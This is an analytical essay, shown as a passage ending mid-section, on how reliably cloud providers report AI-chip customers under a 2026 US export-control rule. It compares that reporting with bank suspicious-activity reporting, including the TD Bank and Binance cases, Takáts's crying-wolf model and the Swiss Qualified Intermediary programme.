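# How reliable are cloud providers' reports on the customers who pay them?

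## What cloud providers must report, and what reporting costs them

A cloud provider is a firm that rents out computing power in its data centres over a network. Most organisations that train or run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems rent from one, since few can afford tens of thousands of specialised chips and a building to house them. Governments would like to know who rents large amounts of this power, and for what. The United States in particular wants to keep it from the armed forces of China and other rivals, and some policymakers also want early notice of powerful new AI systems. Officials can seldom observe the renting, so they turn to the provider, much as they turn to banks for reports of money laundering. Banks and cloud providers are intermediaries here, firms that stand between a regulator and the people the regulator wants to know about. Customers, not the regulator,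 pay the intermediary, and it will often lose a customer by reporting the information the regulator would find most useful.

### How companies rent AI chips

Chip designers such as Nvidia have contract manufacturers make their chips, then sell them to firms that build servers. A cloud provider buys the servers and installs them in its own data centre or in space it leases from a data centre owner. It may rent the machines directly to the company that will use them, or to a reseller that rents them out again under its own name. The biggest providers, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are newer, usually smaller providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers doing AI work usually buy infrastructure as a service, which means they pay for machines by the second or hour, or reserve them for months, and load their own software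 onto them.

Each company in the cloud supply chain knows more about the companies it deals with directly than about anyone further along. A landlord who only leases out the data centre building can read the electricity meter but may never meet the people whose programs run there. The server seller knows which firm took delivery but has no billing records for that firm's customers. Only the company that bills the final customer has much to report, and when the customer buys through a reseller, that company is the reseller rather than the firm that runs the machines.

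The information that providers themselves can see is fairly well established. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using providers as intermediaries for AI regulation. Drawing on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of large and small ones, it sorts this information into five kinds.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
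|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Chips rented, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements of single machines | How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
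| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No | The provider does not normally look |

Providers design their systems and write their contracts so that they don't normally see the information in the last row. They open a customer's files only with permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law requires it. They can use the information in the middle rows to estimate how much computing a customer used, and can probably tell training from other work, at least when the customer isn't trying to hide it.

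Export control depends on knowing who the customer is, and the ownership details in the table are the easiest for a customer to fake. Chip counts and hours of use are hard to falsify, but they don't identify the owner. A provider can therefore have accurate usage records and still be quite wrong about who the customer is. Heim and colleagues still think identity checks are feasible, because so few customers rent at this scale. They point to the closer scrutiny that banks give risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the account.

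### The rule of 19 November 2026

For years American law controlled the export of advanced chips but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could lawfully rent one in a third country.

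The Bureau narrowed that freedom in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. A rule of this type takes effect at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027, so its terms may still change. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

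The rule requires a firm to get a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country, if the firm has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The Bureau decides each application on its merits. If a data centre abroad begins to serve such companies after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must apply at that point.

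The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. American export rules calculate this measure by doubling the trillions of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second, then multiplying by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. If two unconnected providers each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese customer, neither crosses the threshold, and neither can see what the customer rents from the other.

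Three further provisions matter for what providers disclose.

- Commercial recommender systems, the software with which online shops and social networks choose what to show each user, need no licence. The Bureau's reason is that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But whether a customer is running a recommender is a fact about the contents of its work, which the provider cannot normally inspect, so in practice the exemption will lean on the customer's own description.
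- Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster consider some of the Bureau's assertions about the legality of those earlier services contestable.
- Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever will use them, because the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters escape this requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting duties.

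Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in the listed countries. This duty matters because a knowledge standard makes a firm liable only for what it knew or had reason to know. American export regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness when a firm consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. On paper, a provider therefore can't escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant, but someone still has to show that its ignorance was deliberate.

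All of this depends on what providers find out and choose to disclose. The provider asks who owns the customer, adds up the chips, decides whether the recommender exemption fits and applies for a licence if the answers indicate that it needs one. That application serves as the report. A provider files nothing if it honestly concludes that its customer is Singaporean, if it never asked, or if it knows of a parent company in Shenzhen and keeps quiet.

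The government was already relying on private companies to screen customers before November. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, published by the law firm Morgan Lewis in February 2026, describes an arrangement in which data centres carry out risk-based checks in exchange for access to controlled technology. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licences for chip sales to China went further, making the sale conditional on the recipient running "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. These procedures establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Under the rule, the firm doing the checking may itself be Chinese.

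### Earlier proposals for direct reporting

A licensing rule gets information from providers indirectly, whereas several earlier proposals would have required them to report routinely to the government on their customers.

The most detailed proposal is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced AI chips. The paper recommended that the Commerce Department and the industry agree on a threshold in total computing operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report any entity that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

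Egan and Heim preferred this scheme to an outright ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, which a House bill proposed in July 2023. They reasoned that an exported chip cannot be taken back, whereas a provider can measure rented computing and cut it off at any time. They also argued that a ban would push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the US government cannot monitor. Their argument assumes that providers will report what they measure. The scheme as a whole remains a recommendation.

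President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for providers to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement this. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes for all foreign customers, take a risk-based approach to verifying beneficial owners, and report the large training runs. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised blanket identification of foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats, a burden on privacy and a handicap for American firms. Heim and colleagues instead found the plan too narrow, because it left out domestic customers, whose own reports to the government nobody would be able to check. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked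 the executive order in January 2025. The revocation removed the mandate for the training reports, but the identification programmes had a separate legal basis in an order of January 2021.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would add remote access to the export-control statute, so that the Bureau could license chip rentals as it licenses chip shipments. It would not itself require providers to file reports. The November rule achieved much the same result without the bill, by requiring a licence to move the hardware.

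The 2024 and 2026 thresholds would catch very different customers. Providers can estimate a customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time rented and a guess at how fully the customer used them. At 34 percent utilisation, the figure Heim and colleagues use for training, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the 2024 threshold. The November rule therefore reaches far smaller customers, though only from the listed countries. It is also harder for providers to apply, because usage records do not show who owns a customer.

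### The reporter's sum

Suppose that a provider learns that a Chinese parent stands behind one of its customers. The contract brings in 100 million dollars, of which 30 million is margin, the money left over after the cost of serving the customer. If the provider reports, it may lose the customer and the margin with it. If it keeps quiet, it keeps the margin and runs the risk that someone else finds out. Write M for the margin, F for the penalty and p for the chance of independent discovery. Silence pays when

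M > p × F.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps civil fines at a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the rental contract counts as the transaction, the largest fine here is 200 million dollars, and a provider that gains 30 million by staying silent breaks even when the chance of discovery is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 percent. On average, the provider would gain 10 million at a 10 percent chance, where the expected fine is 20 million, and lose 20 million at 25 percent, where it is 50 million. Fines are often below the maximum. A fine of 100 million would double the break-even chance to 30 percent, and a fine below 30 million would make silence profitable even if discovery were certain.

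A low probability of detection, p, weakens enforcement more than the size of the fine does, though debates about enforcement focus mostly on the fine. The provider owns the records that would expose the customer. Unless someone else has a record of the same rental, p is close to zero, and no fine a court would impose is large enough to make up for that.

Officials can also reduce M. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so a report does not always end the contract. If the Bureau granted half of them, a provider that reported would expect to lose 15 million instead of 30 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 7.5 percent. Lenient licensing encourages providers to report, but it also lets more Chinese companies rent the chips.

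The case for trusting providers is that they could lose more than the fine. A hyperscaler expects to deal with the government for decades. Some hold classified government data, and all of them need a steady supply of new chips. Providers also risk future export restrictions under the November rule, and in countries that tolerate evasion the Bureau may put the firms involved on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. If these consequences cost a large provider 800 million dollars in later business on top of the 200 million dollar fine, the break-even chance would drop to 3 percent. One doubtful customer is not worth that risk to such a firm, so it seems fair to expect more honest reports from it than from most providers.

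The argument has two weaknesses. A provider's reputation suffers only if its dishonesty becomes public, so the 800 million is no deterrent if p is zero. A neocloud may also get most of its revenue from a single customer. Reporting that customer could put the firm out of business, so it has little future business to protect by being honest.

A provider has more to lose by reporting a customer it has also invested in. In the example, a stake that would rise by 50 million dollars if the customer kept computing would bring the provider's loss from reporting to 80 million and raise the break-even chance of discovery from 15 to 40 percent. Heim and colleagues, who had in mind the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, because both sides profit from fast progress. They want extra outside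 scrutiny there, a scheme for whistleblowers and, in the longer run, rules that keep providers independent of their customers. An investor usually knows more about the company than a supplier would, so it can less easily plead ignorance. This helps a prosecutor after a violation is discovered but does little to make discovery more likely.

Real firms do not calculate this neatly. The sales manager who earns a commission on the contract is rarely the person who would answer for the fine, and a compliance officer may never hear of the customer. The calculation still helps show which choice the incentives favor and what would have to change to reverse them.

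### Four ways a report can fail

The calculation describes concealment, in which the provider knows a fact it is required to report but stays silent or files something false. Higher fines and a greater chance of discovery both directly affect this decision.

A provider saves money and reduces its risk by not investigating who owns a customer. The provider can accept a Singapore company's registration papers without asking who funds the company, and truthfully say that it knew of no Chinese parent. Under a knowledge standard, this lowers the expected fine even if the real owner comes to light, because investigators must then prove what the provider knew or avoided knowing. If they succeed half the time, the break-even chance of discovery in the example rises from 15 to 30 percent. The standard remedy is a due-diligence duty, which makes failing to ask an offence in itself, but the duty is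 only as effective as the inspection of providers' files.

A provider may also be unable to see who a customer is or what it is doing. The customer may sit behind a reseller, present forged ownership papers, split its work among several providers, or describe another kind of model as a recommender. Raising the fine does not help a provider tell honest customers from dishonest ones, though lowering it might tempt the provider to stop trying. Information from elsewhere does help, such as a shared registry of chips or a government's intelligence on front companies.

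These three together make up underreporting, the failure to report what the rules require. Defensive reporting is the opposite fault, in which the provider files many low-value reports to avoid blame and makes the useful ones harder to find. Suppose that a confidential report costs 1,000 dollars to prepare and does not drive the customer away, and that missing a bad customer carries the expected fine of 30 million dollars from the example. The provider then does best to report everyone whose chance of being bad is above one in 30,000, which is nearly everyone. Under a licensing rule, the same caution would lead providers to file needless applications or refuse any customer who has a Chinese director. Raising the fine to discourage concealment increases defensive reporting, so a regulator cannot fix both faults with the fine alone.

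### Why underreporting needs a second measure

A regulator who has only the reports cannot tell how many are missing, because the number received depends on both how many customers are reportable and what share of them providers report. Forty reports might mean that there were forty such customers and providers reported them all, or that there were four hundred and providers reported 10 percent. If the number rises from forty to sixty, customers might be evading more or providers might be reporting more honestly.

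A second measurement resolves the ambiguity. Suppose that officials investigate a random sample of large customers themselves, which is known as a back-check. They find twelve customers whom the providers should have reported, and the files show reports on three. The reporting rate is then about a quarter, so the forty reports represent roughly 160 cases. The reports alone could not have given this estimate, though it is rough because it rests on only twelve cases.

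The second measure must come from a source the provider does not control. Comparing a provider's report with its own billing system may catch clerical errors, but it will not catch a firm that altered both or never asked who the customer was. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks of providers and a registry that records each sale and transfer of advanced chips. Either would reveal underreporting and, by raising p, make it unprofitable.

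Intermediaries paid by the customers they report on have been caught hiding or missing things only when a second record turned up, such as a leaked file, a confession or an outside test. Without such a record, a firm's history looks clean even if it reported nothing it should have. The number of exposed cases is therefore a minimum. Unless someone has checked cloud providers' reports against another source, the low number of proven failures is weak evidence that those reports are reliable.

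## Banks that report suspicious customers

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above 10,000 dollars, whoever makes it. Criminals responded by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which is confidential and depends on the bank's own judgement. Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), an economic model of the system, that officials left the meaning of suspicion deliberately vague so that launderers could not learn the rule and stay just inside it.

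### How a suspicious activity report works

The current rule is *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A bank must file a report when a transaction involves at least 5,000 dollars and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things: (1) the money comes from crime or the customer is hiding its origin; (2) the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, for instance by splitting deposits; or (3) the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or doesn't fit the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after looking into it.

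A bank has 30 calendar days to file its report after it first detects the suspicious facts, and another 30 if it has not yet identified a suspect. If the suspected money laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone a law enforcement agency at once. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that passes reports on to investigators, and the bank keeps the supporting documents for five years.

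Nobody at the bank may tell the customer that a report exists. If a court subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and notify FinCEN. This secrecy stops suspects from moving their money. It also makes reporting easier for the bank, because customers who don't know about a report can't get angry about it. The rule protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for filing a report or not telling the customer, although the law firm Gunster's *SAR Filers Beware* cautions that courts do not treat the immunity as absolute.

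FinCEN and the agencies it delegates to, mainly the federal bank regulators, examine banks for compliance. Examiners can demand the documents behind any report. They also review the bank's compliance programme, which must include internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. The bank chooses and pays the tester. Because the reports are secret, examiners and criminal investigators are nearly the only outsiders who can notice that one is missing.

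Cloud reporting under the November 2026 rule lacks most of this. Odd behaviour by a customer does not by itself oblige a provider to apply for a licence. Providers face no deadline that runs from the day they first become suspicious. Nothing stops a provider from telling the customer, who will usually have to supply the ownership papers for the application anyway. The rule does not give providers that volunteer a suspicion the kind of immunity banks have, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts which customer records firms offering remote computing to the public may give the government. The Commerce Department can demand records and visit sites, but it has no permanent staff of examiners who inspect every large provider on a schedule.

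Banks report on paying customers under favourable conditions, with secrecy, immunity and regular inspection. If banks still fail to report, cloud providers can hardly be expected to do better without those conditions.

### TD Bank

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, and its American parent company pleaded guilty to federal crimes. According to the IRS announcement *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's offence was conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate currency reports and launder money.

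Staff cannot read every payment, so banks run software that flags unusual ones for them to examine. Prosecutors found that TD's software did not monitor 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, worth about 18.3 trillion dollars, between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had deliberately left out most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries most payrolls and direct debits. It had no reports to file on most of the unmonitored transactions because it never examined them.

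The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the official page on the case, dates the bank's neglect from January 2014 to October 2023 and attributes it to senior executives who put a "flat cost paradigm" ahead of known risks. Under this policy, budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew. Regulators had already fined TD 37.5 million dollars in 2013 for failing to report on a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme, but the fine evidently did not lead the executives to spend more.

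Criminal networks moved more than 670 million dollars through the bank, according to *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties* in the Morristown Minute, a New Jersey news site. The largest network brought in some 470 million dollars of this as cash, rather than through the channels the bank left unmonitored, and gave employees gift cards worth more than 57,000 dollars. The bank filed currency reports on these deposits but left the name of the man making them off hundreds of the forms. Head office chose not to monitor most payments, but better software would have done little about the branches, where staff watched some of the worst customers come in with bags of cash and kept serving them.

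Federal regulators and TD's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring during those years, but the bank did not fix it. The breakthrough came from investigators who were pursuing the launderers. Prosecutors in New Jersey obtained a guilty plea from the head of the largest network in February 2022, more than two years before they charged the bank. TD did not voluntarily disclose its own wrongdoing. Morgan (2024), in *TD Bank pleads guilty and receives $1.8 billion in penalties*, lists the agencies that worked on the case, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the tax authority's criminal investigators. Banks evidently find it much easier to tolerate an examiner's finding that a programme is weak than a drug agent's finding that a particular customer is a criminal.

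TD forfeited about 452 million dollars and paid a criminal fine of about 1.43 billion. Civil penalties brought the total to roughly 3 billion (Legal Newsline, *TD Bank pleads guilty; faces $1.8 billion penalty for money laundering violations*, 2024). That is about 300 million dollars a year over almost ten years of neglect, and executives who thought discovery unlikely would have given that cost much less weight. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, also capped TD's American assets. The cap may deter large banks more than the fine because it limits their future growth and they cannot budget for it.

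### Binance

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world, did not file a single suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Consent Order* (2023), which settled the case, puts its daily volume above that of roughly the next nine exchanges combined. Under American law, Binance was a money services business, which must report suspicious transactions much as a bank does. It wilfully failed to report well over 100,000 of them, according to a government release carried by the IRS. Its former chief compliance officer had told staff that the chief executive's policy was not to report such transactions.

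The exchange had a commercial motive not to report some customers. In 2019 it launched a separate American platform and sent some customers there. A&O Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange AML Related Violations* recounts that the exchange let some of its largest American users stay on its main, unregistered platform, and those users brought in much of its trading volume and revenue. Reporting them, or even checking who they were, would have put that revenue at risk.

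In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion in criminal penalties and forfeiture. FinCEN's penalty was $3.4 billion, which partly overlaps with that sum because the agencies credited payments to one another. FinCEN also imposed a five-year monitor and required Binance to leave the United States completely. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

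FinCEN had the clearest evidence all along, because its own database held no reports from Binance, and a firm of that size that files none cannot be complying. But the lack of reports reveals a violation only if someone knows that the firm falls under the rules and how much business it does in the United States, and Binance had never registered. Investigators needed evidence from inside the company to establish how many American users it had and what its executives knew. They could also see many cryptocurrency transfers on a public ledger, an advantage that bank investigators lack.

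A missing report would be harder to spot among cloud providers than among banks, because an honest provider with no large Chinese customers also files nothing under the November rule.

### The crying-wolf model

In Takáts's model, raising the fines after cases like these can make reports less useful, even if every bank is honest. He assumes that a bank can only report a transfer or not report it, and cannot pass on everything it knows. The government fines a bank for failing to report a launderer who is later caught, but never for filing a needless report. The bank is always unsure whether a transfer is money laundering, and it has to pay for both monitoring transfers and filing reports.

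Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering, and its monitoring correctly classifies 90% of both the laundering and the honest transfers. It flags 90 laundering transfers and 90 honest ones as suspicious, so half of the flagged transfers are laundering. Of the 820 transfers it doesn't flag, 10 are laundering, or one in 82.

The authorities in the model divide their effort between groups of transfers according to how likely each group is to contain crime. Suppose they can investigate 100 of 1,000 transfers. If the bank reports the 180 suspicious ones, they investigate 90 of those and 10 of the other 820, and catch about 45 launderers. If the bank reports nothing, or reports all 1,000, they can't tell which transfers are suspicious, so they pick 100 at random and catch about 10.

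The size of the fine determines which of these happens. If monitoring costs 10 dollars a transfer and filing a report costs 100, then monitoring every transfer and reporting the suspicious ones costs the bank 28,000 dollars. The bank then avoids fines on 90 launderers, each of whom the authorities would have had a one in 82 chance of catching, so this is worthwhile if the fine is above about 25,500 dollars. A transfer that looks clean has a 1/82 × 1/82, or one in 6,724, chance of being a crime that the authorities investigate. Reporting it as well costs 100 dollars, so the bank will do so once the fine passes 672,400 dollars.

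| Fine for each missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports filed | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 3,100 dollars | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| About 25,500 to 672,400 dollars | Monitors and reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 45 |
| Above 672,400 dollars | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10 |

Between 3,100 and 25,500 dollars, neither the bank nor the authorities can settle on one course of action. If the bank does not monitor, the authorities search unreported transfers harder, which makes monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Once the bank monitors, the authorities search those transfers less, and the bank no longer has a reason to keep monitoring.

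Takáts calls the rise and fall in the last column the "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. The change is abrupt here because the bank sees only two grades of suspicion. With many grades, the useful reports would get lost gradually as the fine rose.

Some of Takáts's conclusions are counterintuitive. He argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then search unreported transfers harder, which already puts pressure on the bank to report. Cheaper filing can also do harm. If software cut the cost of a report in the example to one dollar, the bank would report everything at any fine above 6,724 dollars, but it would take a fine of about 9,300 dollars to make it monitor at all, so no fine would produce useful reports. Takáts therefore suggests charging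 banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole, and promising banks with a good reporting record a period free of fines.

The weak point is his premise that banks are "honest informants" for whom the only cost of reporting is some paperwork. Binance was not an honest informant, and neither were the TD employees who took gift cards. The model can count a lost customer as an extra cost of filing. If each report also cost the bank 5,000 dollars in lost business, the useful range of fines in the example would rise to between about 845,000 dollars and 34 million dollars. A fine of 500,000 dollars, which worked well before, would no longer keep the bank monitoring.

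Cloud providers are closer to this second case than to the first, because they cannot report in secret and they lose a large contract when a licence is refused. They therefore need heavier fines than banks do, and are less likely to flood the authorities with reports. Few customers rent thousands of chips, and an official can read a few hundred applications a year. The danger of defensive reporting would return if a rule made providers report every small customer who looked odd.

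### Filings, prosecutions and use

Takáts tested his model against American figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply, and FinCEN's fines for reporting failures went from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained of defensive filing and worried that banks saw filing more reports, regardless of suspicion, as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny". Banks had also mistakenly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

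The pattern fits, but it rests on only a handful of annual figures for one country. Prosecutors had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and might have brought fewer laundering cases regardless of what the banks did. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed the same, and supports this with estimates he admits cannot be precise.

Filing kept growing afterwards, from nearly 700,000 suspicious activity reports across all types of firm in 2004 to about 4.6 million in the government's 2023 fiscal year. There is less data on how many of these reports investigators use. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks about the reports they filed in 2017. At the median bank, 4 percent had led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and banks only learn that a report was used when an investigator contacts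 them. Agents can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank, so the share of reports used is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

The model also doesn't account for these searches. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can find the relevant report among millions, and the others do no harm. Large numbers of reports can also reveal patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of scams in which criminals befriend victims online and talk them into fake investments. It linked about 12.7 billion dollars in suspicious activity to 33,904 reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The crying-wolf problem is most serious when officials use the reports to identify suspects. Export officials looking for unknown Chinese customers of cloud providers would use the reports this way.

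### Whether inspections make banks report more

The best evidence on enforcement comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian anti-money-laundering authority. The data show which banks the authorities inspected on site, what the authorities did next, and how many reports each bank filed before and after, with a measure of the reports' quality. The study's difference-in-differences design compares the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. If, for example, filings rose from 100 to 140 at inspected banks and from 100 to 110 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 30, since the other 10 would probably have come anyway.

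Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed the inspection with some kind of intervention. Higher-quality reports increased too, although the crying-wolf theory gave reason to fear that only low-quality ones would. These banks must have been failing to report things that they had seen or could have found by looking. The main doubt is about how the banks were chosen, since inspectors don't pick them at random. If they went to banks whose filings had just dipped, some of the later rise would have happened anyway.

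The result is compatible with Takáts's model, in which more pressure on banks first improves the information they report and then worsens it. The Italian banks may have been in the range where more pressure still helps. It is less clear where American banks fall. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the American regime as expansive and expensive, and find the public and academic debate about it "extremely limited".

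Competition should make banks less willing to question profitable customers, who may leave for a bank that doesn't. The risk is greater when customers can move easily. Binance's treatment of its biggest American traders fits this explanation, since they could have switched exchanges within minutes. But one exchange can't replace a comparison of many banks, and a regulator that presses every competitor at once removes much of the advantage of being lax. Customers who rent AI chips also have alternatives, although moving a large training run is harder than moving a trading account.

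### Lighter duties since 2025

American and European regulators have moved over the years from fixed rules to a "risk-based" approach, under which banks concentrate on their riskier customers. One reason for the switch was excessive reporting (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, 2022). The United States has recently moved further in this direction.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators issued joint guidance that discourages some defensive habits. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) tells banks that a transaction near 10,000 dollars does not by itself call for a report, that they need not run a separate review of a customer after filing one, and that they need not record why they decided against filing. The first two points should remove reports of little value. The third also saves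 work, but an examiner would use those records to find out whether a bank had looked into a customer and decided not to report him. A regulator that wants fewer useless reports could drop the first two requirements and still make banks record these decisions.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would change how regulators judge a bank's whole programme. Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measures success by the volume of paperwork, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Regulators would concentrate on banks that never set up an effective programme. They would generally not take significant action against a bank for running its programme badly unless there was a "significant or systemic failure", according to *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, by the law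 firm Paul, Weiss. TD's ten years of neglect would surely count as such a failure, though a single branch that took cash from a single launderer might not. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. In October the overhaul was still a proposal, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate about whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

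The thresholds for reporting may rise. Two bills in Congress would raise certain thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 and the threshold for currency reports from $10,000 to $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that the Treasury might raise the thresholds itself (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September the Treasury was also considering whether to take account of how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A bank knows more about what is normal for an established customer, but it also has more revenue to lose, and Binance protected the customers who were worth most to it.

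Regulators have kept punishing wilful violations. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services 125 million dollars. This was FinCEN's largest penalty against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act and its second against the firm. A month earlier, New York's financial regulator announced a 50 million dollar settlement with the Swedish bank Swedbank for withholding information from the regulator. That investigation began with the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of a law firm's files on offshore companies, so here too the first evidence came from outside the bank's own reports.

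The government has meanwhile given up a record that could have helped it check the banks' information. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies were to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN, but Morrison Foerster reports that a final rule of August 2026 permanently exempts companies formed in the United States. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) describes a Treasury proposal in November to make another relief permanent, under which banks need not verify a business customer's owners again each time it opens a new account. The proposal would also specify the information banks must collect about each owner, so banks will still ask who the owners are. But an official who wants to compare the answer with a federal register will find no entry for a Delaware company whose owner lives in Shenzhen,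 whether the company is opening a bank account or renting chips.

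## Swiss banks that reported on American clients

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, can examine banks in the United States but generally has no legal power to audit those in Switzerland. In 2001 it therefore began offering foreign banks a privilege if they would report on their own customers. The Qualified Intermediary programme, as it is called, is a close precedent for asking a data centre in Malaysia to vouch for its tenants.

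### How the programme worked

The United States taxes Americans on their income from anywhere in the world. It taxes foreigners on only some of their American income, taking 30 percent of dividends (less under many treaties) and nothing from most interest, so an American investor can pay less tax by posing as a foreigner. From 2001, American financial firms had to withhold 30 percent of the investment income they sent to a foreign bank unless the bank named the owners of the accounts. Many banks objected because naming the owners meant giving their client lists to American competitors and undermining bank secrecy.

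The programme let Swiss banks keep most of their clients' names from the IRS. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), a participating bank verified its customers under its own country's know-your-customer rules, and each customer who traded American securities declared on a form whether they were American or foreign. The bank sent the IRS a yearly report on each American, with a name, a tax number and the payments. For everyone else it reported only a total for each type of income. If 400 foreign clients together received $10 million in dividends and no treaty lowered the rate, the IRS got $3 million in tax and a form showing one total. It could not tell from the form whether one of the 400 was a Panamanian company with an owner in Florida.

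About 7,000 institutions signed up for the Qualified Intermediary (QI) programme. A banker at LGT, a bank owned by Liechtenstein's royal family, told colleagues in 2001 that the programme was worth the trouble because "there is No Banking Secrecy without QI Status".

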